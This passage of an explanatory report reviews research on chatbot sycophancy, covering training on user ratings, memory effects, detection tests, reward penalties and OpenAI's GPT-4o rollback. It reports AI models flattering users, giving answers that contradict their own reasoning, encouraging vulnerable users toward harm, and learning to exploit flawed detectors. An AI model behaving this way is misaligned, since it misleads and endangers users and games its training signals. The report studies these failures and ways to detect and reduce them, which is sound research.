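Williams and colleagues built their settings to make feedback gaming possible. The booking software always failed. Risky actions also led to better ratings later in the conversation, which they call unrealistic. They wanted to show that this kind of harm could emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They considered an experiment with real users too expensive and, in some settings, possibly unethical.

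They found similar harm after training Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are all small by current standards. A larger model's safety training might be harder to undo, but the model might also be better at recognising gameable users.

The study closest to a replication is *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), in which Hu, Wang and colleagues simulated conversations with an AI therapist and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the users' ratings. They varied the share of "biased" users, who brought harmful ideas to the conversation, and then tested the model's honesty on unrelated questions. One test counted how often the model's answer contradicted the belief shown in its reasoning.

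With no biased users, the model was deceptive in 27.9% of cases. When 10% of users were biased, the figure was 30.5% or 31.1%, depending on the training method. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 180 questions, so the difference is only five or six answers and could easily be chance. When all users were biased, the rise was clearer, to 36.5%, if the model was trained to imitate its best-rated conversations, but with KTO the figure reached only 32.2%. The part of the test about sycophancy showed no consistent increase.

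On another test, which pressures models to misstate facts, training with 5% biased users lowered the honesty score from 48.0 to 41.4. This is some evidence that a minority's ratings can make a model less honest in general. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the model treated biased users differently from others, so the central finding about targeting still lacks an independent replication.

### Do real users approve of harmful answers?

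Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few companies publicly known to train on users' approval. This fits their theory, but it is weak evidence because those companies made companion chatbots, which may attract more vulnerable people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used an automated system to look for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs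 that the user was severely vulnerable.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

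These results make gameable users more plausible, but they measure the potential for harm, and the researchers could seldom tell what happened afterwards. People may have approved of a risky conversation because it was also warm or useful. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative, and many soon regretted it. In about 50 others, people adopted elaborate false beliefs, and most still held them when the conversation ended, so they would have had no reason to withdraw a thumbs-up.

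The study also did not train a new model on the ratings, so it is evidence that some users reward risky answers, but not that Claude learned to seek them out.

### What memory adds

Developers now routinely give chatbots notes about their users, much like those in the simulated therapy sessions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such notes using real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, and gave the profiles to five models. The models then advised on ten personal disputes adapted from Reddit. In all ten, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong.

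Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile raised that share by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. Giving the first three models the original conversations had a much smaller effect, of 2 to 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise answers that came with the profiles may have mattered more than the facts about the user.

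*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that condensed memories can cause more sycophancy than full conversations. It compared three memory systems with plain chat history and traced much of the extra sycophancy to the step that extracts memories. Memory also allows a new kind of error, in which a user refers to something they never told the chatbot and it claims to remember. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-level sycophancy.

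In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement with an invented person. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

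The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to be challenged. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from such people, compared with 14% from people who invited disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in three public collections of human ratings, where raters favoured validating answers slightly overall, but more strongly when the user showed little openness to disagreement. A model trained on such ratings could learn to flatter the people least likely to object, but the researchers did not train one to test this.

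These experiments on memory measured how already trained models respond to information about a user. They don't show that the models learned to agree more from users' ratings, and most of the extra agreement was far milder than telling an addict to relapse. To connect these results with the simulations, researchers would need to train two versions of a chatbot on the same real ratings, one with access to stored memories about users and one without, and compare how each responds to the people who had rewarded bad advice.

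## How can a drift toward flattery be detected and reduced?

Developers can test for flattery directly, for instance by asking a chatbot the same question with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt. They can't rely on approval ratings, which tend to rise as the flattery gets worse. They can reduce flattery by giving users' ratings less weight in training or by penalising agreement with false beliefs. Instructing the chatbot to put accuracy first also works well, but it can make its replies cold. No published measurement shows whether the drift is generally slow.

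### Is the drift slow?

A drift toward flattery could be slow in three ways. The bias might build up over many updates, pre-release checks might keep missing it, or users might take a long time to notice it.

GPT-4o's users noticed the last increase in flattery within days, but OpenAI, which released the model in May 2024, had no release test for sycophancy until after the rollback a year later. Nobody outside the company knows how long the bias took to build up, because OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the five major updates it made to the model's personality and helpfulness in that year. The flattery could have grown steadily, or most of it could have arrived in the last two updates, which Altman complained about.

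The theory doesn't predict a slow drift either. In the Great Wall illustration, one strong round of training had the same effect as two weaker ones, so the speed depends on how much each round changes the model and how often the developer trains it. Ten weak rounds would take about two days on the five-hour cycle used for Cursor's coding assistant, and nearly a year on the schedule used for Meta's chatbot characters.

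In one study, flattery rose and then fell across three generations of Google's Gemini models. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested the models on 350 prompts that invited flattery and scored their answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then returned to roughly the earlier level with Gemini 3.0. This looks more like a sudden increase that was later corrected than a slow drift, but the evidence is fairly weak. Keough worked alone and used a Gemini model to grade the answers, including its own. He was also one of the five people who checked its grades, and three of the others were his relatives.

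*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 54 models from eight companies by release date. The study sent each model the same 60 messages, in which a user leaned one way on a decision, and counted the considerations the model offered for and against. Every model offered more in favour of the user's leaning. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been too small to distinguish from chance.

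Measuring the drift would require following one chatbot through successive rounds of training on users' ratings, and neither comparison does this. Outsiders would find it difficult, because a company can change a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API and got the reverse of what another group had found two months earlier, while the results for GPT-4o had hardly changed. OpenAI may have altered GPT-5 in between, or the test may be unreliable.

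Some flattery may not come from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The table shows how sycophantic the models were after learning from example answers, and then after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
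| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a later training stage. Users' approval is very unlikely to explain that rise, because this stage rewarded answers that a program could check.

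These results don't rule out thumbs ratings as a source of flattery, since none of the three models was trained on ratings that a public chatbot's users gave to answers to their own questions. But they do mean that a developer who looks for flattery only in the ratings could miss much of it in the example answers. Other research suggests that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged mostly appeared only after the later stages of training.

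### Why approval ratings don't raise the alarm

Suppose an update raises a chatbot's agreement with the Great Wall believer from 20% to 41%, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. Raters comparing the two versions' answers would then prefer the new version 51% of the time, which a developer would see as a slight improvement. An alarm triggered by falling approval would not go off, and one triggered by rising approval would also go off whenever the chatbot really got better.

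Approval might eventually fall if flattery became excessive. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

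This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred flattery, but their study compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, whereas the ordinary chatbot in this experiment was already sycophantic. People may like flattery up to a point, in which case a developer would see approval fall only after the chatbot had passed that point. GPT-4o's April update did well in its A/B tests, so the point may be quite high for general conversation.

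### Tests that can detect flattery

The most direct test is to ask a chatbot the same question with and without stating what the user believes. If it wrongly says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon in 5 of 100 answers to the plain question, and in 30 of 100 when the user says they have always heard this, the stated belief accounts for 25 of the 30 errors. A developer needs the plain version to tell how many errors come from ignorance rather than flattery.

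Some tests don't include a version of the question that omits the user's views. In one that Yang and colleagues used, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that sides with the user counts as sycophantic even if it would have given the same answer without the description.

A chatbot can pass this kind of test by not taking a side. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with users much less often than older models did, but took a neutral position much more often. The test also doesn't measure overpraise or detect a chatbot that flatters only users with a certain profile.

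Developers can also challenge a chatbot after it answers correctly. In SycEval, another test that Yang and colleagues used, the chatbot answers questions about mathematics and medicine and then faces four increasingly forceful kinds of objection: a plain contradiction, an appeal to authority, an argument, and a citation. The sycophancy score is how often the chatbot abandons a right answer for a wrong one.

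A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When a user objects, it abandons 8 of its right answers but corrects 10 of its 20 wrong ones, which raises its score to 82. A test that counted only the 8 abandoned answers would make the model look worse than it is.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the length of the reply also affects how caving in relates to self-correction. When a model had no room to finish reasoning, both behaved like results of a single tendency to change its answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When it had enough room, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. A developer who tests only one-word answers may therefore train away useful self-correction.

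A test that raises only one objection may also miss sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed each chatbot over five messages, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

When a question has no factual answer, developers can compare the chatbot's verdict with the verdicts of people who have no stake in it. ELEPHANT, the third test in Yang and colleagues' experiment, does this with Reddit users' verdicts on personal disputes. It also includes 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same story from each side. A chatbot that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one of them, and developers can detect this without knowing which. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes Syco-Bench, which checks whether a model sides with the user over a friend and whether it rates an idea more highly when the user came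 up with it.

But independent raters can be wrong too. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that ELEPHANT has a further problem because it counts emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy. A chatbot that says "that sounds painful" before disagreeing can score worse than one that just disagrees.

Developers could measure what happens to people after they take a chatbot's advice. Conlon and Schwardmann did a short version of this by recording participants' initial leanings and then their choices. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who used it moved 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings, compared with people who had no chatbot. They also made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. A more sycophantic version lost much of this benefit, but it did not push people further toward what they already wanted.

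A chatbot can sound flattering and still give people information that improves their decisions. A test that only counts flattering sentences would miss that benefit. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment covered 30 kinds of decision, but participants chose immediately after the conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm when someone's self-image is at stake.

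Nobody seems to have published a test that follows a chatbot's users for weeks. A month after people sought advice about a quarrel, a developer could ask them whether they had made up with the other person and whether they still thought the advice was good. Many wouldn't reply, and it would be hard to tell how much the chatbot had affected the outcome. Someone who had come to believe something false might still be satisfied. And if a company trains its chatbot every few hours, the answers would be about a version it had replaced long ago.

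Finally, experienced people can talk to the chatbot before release and stop the launch if something seems wrong. They can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for, as some of OpenAI's staff apparently did with GPT-4o. But they can hold only a limited number of conversations, usually without the months of stored memories that a real user has. They may also get used to flattery that increases slightly with each version, so they should probably compare a new version with one from a year earlier as well as with the previous one.

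### Changing what training rewards

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that developers should give users' satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with an appropriate correction. They can do this only if they know when a correction is appropriate, so it is easier to reduce the weight everywhere. In the invented example about GPT-4o's reward signals, cutting the thumbs signal from 40% to 30% of the total was enough to make training favour honesty again.

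Relying less on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings loses some useful information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also helps only if the other training signals favour honesty. If the main reward model was trained on ratings from people who liked agreement, giving it more weight could make the flattery worse.

Developers can also have strangers, rather than the people who asked the questions, rate the answers. This would reduce flattery if the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right. But developers would have to recruit and pay the strangers, and get permission to show them other people's conversations.

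Another option is to replace preferences with rules. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that asking people which answer is better encourages them to reward agreement, whereas asking what is wrong with an answer produces claims that can be checked one at a time. He recommends teaching models what to avoid, as Anthropic does with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

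This is plausible for factual errors. A rule against endorsing false claims would catch the wrong answer about the Great Wall, whatever the user felt about it. It is less convincing for personal advice, where flattery may mean leaving out the other person's side. Cheng presents no experiments of his own, and one method he cites as successful is KTO, which Williams and colleagues used to train chatbots that encouraged drug use. The Great Wall believer's thumbs-down on a correct answer is also negative feedback, so the benefit has to come from the rules.

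A model that applies the rules can also make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot trained on its scores will learn to exploit them. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their own automated judge as a reward signal. They add that there is no established way to fix sycophancy during training yet, and cite two studies in which models became sycophantic even after researchers carefully filtered the training data.

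### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They ask for the smallest change that stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than it was at the start.

In the 55% illustration, every agreeing answer has a reward about 0.20 higher than every correction. A penalty of 0.20 removes the gap, so training no longer changes the balance between them, and the chatbot keeps agreeing with the Great Wall believer in 20% of its answers.

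When rewards vary within each group, the penalty is

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers / the same average for corrections),

or zero if this is negative. Take the earlier example in which agreeing answers all had a reward of 1, while 5% of corrections had a reward of 3 and the rest had 0. At β = 1 the averages are 2.72 and 1.95, so the penalty is ln(2.72/1.95), or about 0.33. At β = 2 they are 7.4 and 21.1, and the penalty is zero, because the excellent corrections already push agreement down.

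The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing answers by the same amount, so training still favours clearer and kinder answers, both among those that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this method produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

The penalty keeps sycophancy at its starting level, which is a modest goal if that level is already high, as it was in the models Yang and colleagues tested. A developer could reduce it further with a larger penalty. In the illustration, a penalty of 0.40 at β = 5 would reduce agreement from 20% to about 8%, but the result would no longer be the smallest possible change.

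Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all questions that contain a false belief, because calculating a separate one for every question would take too much computation. This would stop sycophancy from rising on average, though it could still rise on some questions and fall more than necessary on others.

Detecting agreement is the harder problem. The developer needs to know which questions contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Another language model could judge this, or a simple classifier could detect it from the chatbot's internal activity. But people often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from mild support.

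Small errors in the detector matter more as training pushes harder. Suppose it misses one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps those that say "plenty of people have seen it that way". Those answers escape the penalty and keep their 0.20 advantage. As the chatbot learns to flatter in the style the detector misses, agreement rises from 20% to 23% at β = 5, 29% at β = 10, and 91% at β = 30.

Nobody has yet trained a chatbot with the penalty in its minimal form. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a cruder penalty. They subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and used the result to pick the best of several answers, which reduced sycophancy. This is encouraging, although picking among finished answers is easier than training a model that can adapt to the detector. Shapira and colleagues consider it fairly easy to reduce sycophancy with a reliable detector.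 They think the more important question is whether developers can do so without losing the other benefits of preference training, which they did not test.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to change both its training and its release process. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback, and steer its models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts. The second added that OpenAI would:

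- include tests for sycophancy in its release process;
- let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first of these for GPT-5, which it released that August. In GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI claims "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (64% lower) and 4 for the version that reasons before answering.

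OpenAI also seems to have changed what it measures in A/B tests. Its tests of GPT-4o measured whether people liked the answers, while those of GPT-5 measured how often the answers were sycophantic. According to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI designed the tests and reported the results, and the online figures were preliminary.

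OpenAI ran related checks on later models. In the card for GPT-5.2, it reports that the model scored higher than GPT-5.1 on tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI had still released GPT-5.1, so a relatively low score does not necessarily block a launch, though the company may have considered the score good enough. OpenAI says it continues to monitor its safety categories after the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant.

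It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept the other promises. There seems to be no public case in which it held back a model because of flattery, but it may still be keeping that promise, since if the process works well, staff may fix such problems before anyone outside hears of them. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much weight it gives that measure, which matters because the promise about long-term satisfaction concerned the cause of the problem.

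Outside testing supports the claim that GPT-5 was an improvement, but a smaller one than OpenAI's figures might suggest. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that, in the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed more. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, though the researchers had chosen conversations that might encourage delusions.

### How sycophantic are the chatbots of 2026?

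Developers report low levels of sycophancy in their latest models. Anthropic had an automated system investigate each of its models about 4,000 times for excessive praise, agreement or apology, and score the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). The difference is small, and the published averages don't include margins of error.

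Pulipaka and colleagues got much worse results from eight leading models because they tried to make the models fail. They wrote 500 scenarios for a simulated user who keeps pushing for a particular answer. In one, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, has no evidence, and wants help with a complaint. A good answer acknowledges the frustration without accepting the accusation. An automated judge scored each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for coldness, which covered ignoring or distorting what the user shared and overriding their choices.

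With ordinary instructions, the share of conversations that failed on sycophancy ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed in about half or more. Grok failed by being too cold in 26% of the scenarios designed to test for coldness, while the other models did so in at most 5.5%.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but coldness also rose in all eight, and the rise was statistically significant in five. The table gives the results for two models, and for a third set of instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

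| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | under 2% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen the second set of instructions, which made Gemini respond coldly in two-fifths of the conversations that called for sympathy. The third set prevented most of this coldness in all four models it was tested on. But the researchers had tuned that set to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

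The models overcorrected in how they treated people's feelings, but the judge never found one refusing to revise its answer when the user produced good evidence, even under the instruction to put accuracy first.

The researchers built two versions of each scenario. When only one version made a DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models flatter people in everyday use. The judge was also a language model, but it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

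Other experiments have had conflicting results on how well instructions work. In Keough's test of Gemini models, a short instruction to put truth above agreement reduced the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and did better than an elaborate procedure for checking claims. But *SWAY* (2026) found that "Do not be sycophantic" had little effect on most models and made some of them worse. Those models had to answer with a single "yes" or "no", which may have left them no room to correct the user's assumption. An instruction to challenge false claims may also be easier to follow than one to avoid a general fault.

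Even when instructions work, the model keeps whatever tendency it learned in training. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested conversations of only five exchanges, whereas many of the people who came to harm with GPT-4o had been talking to it for months.
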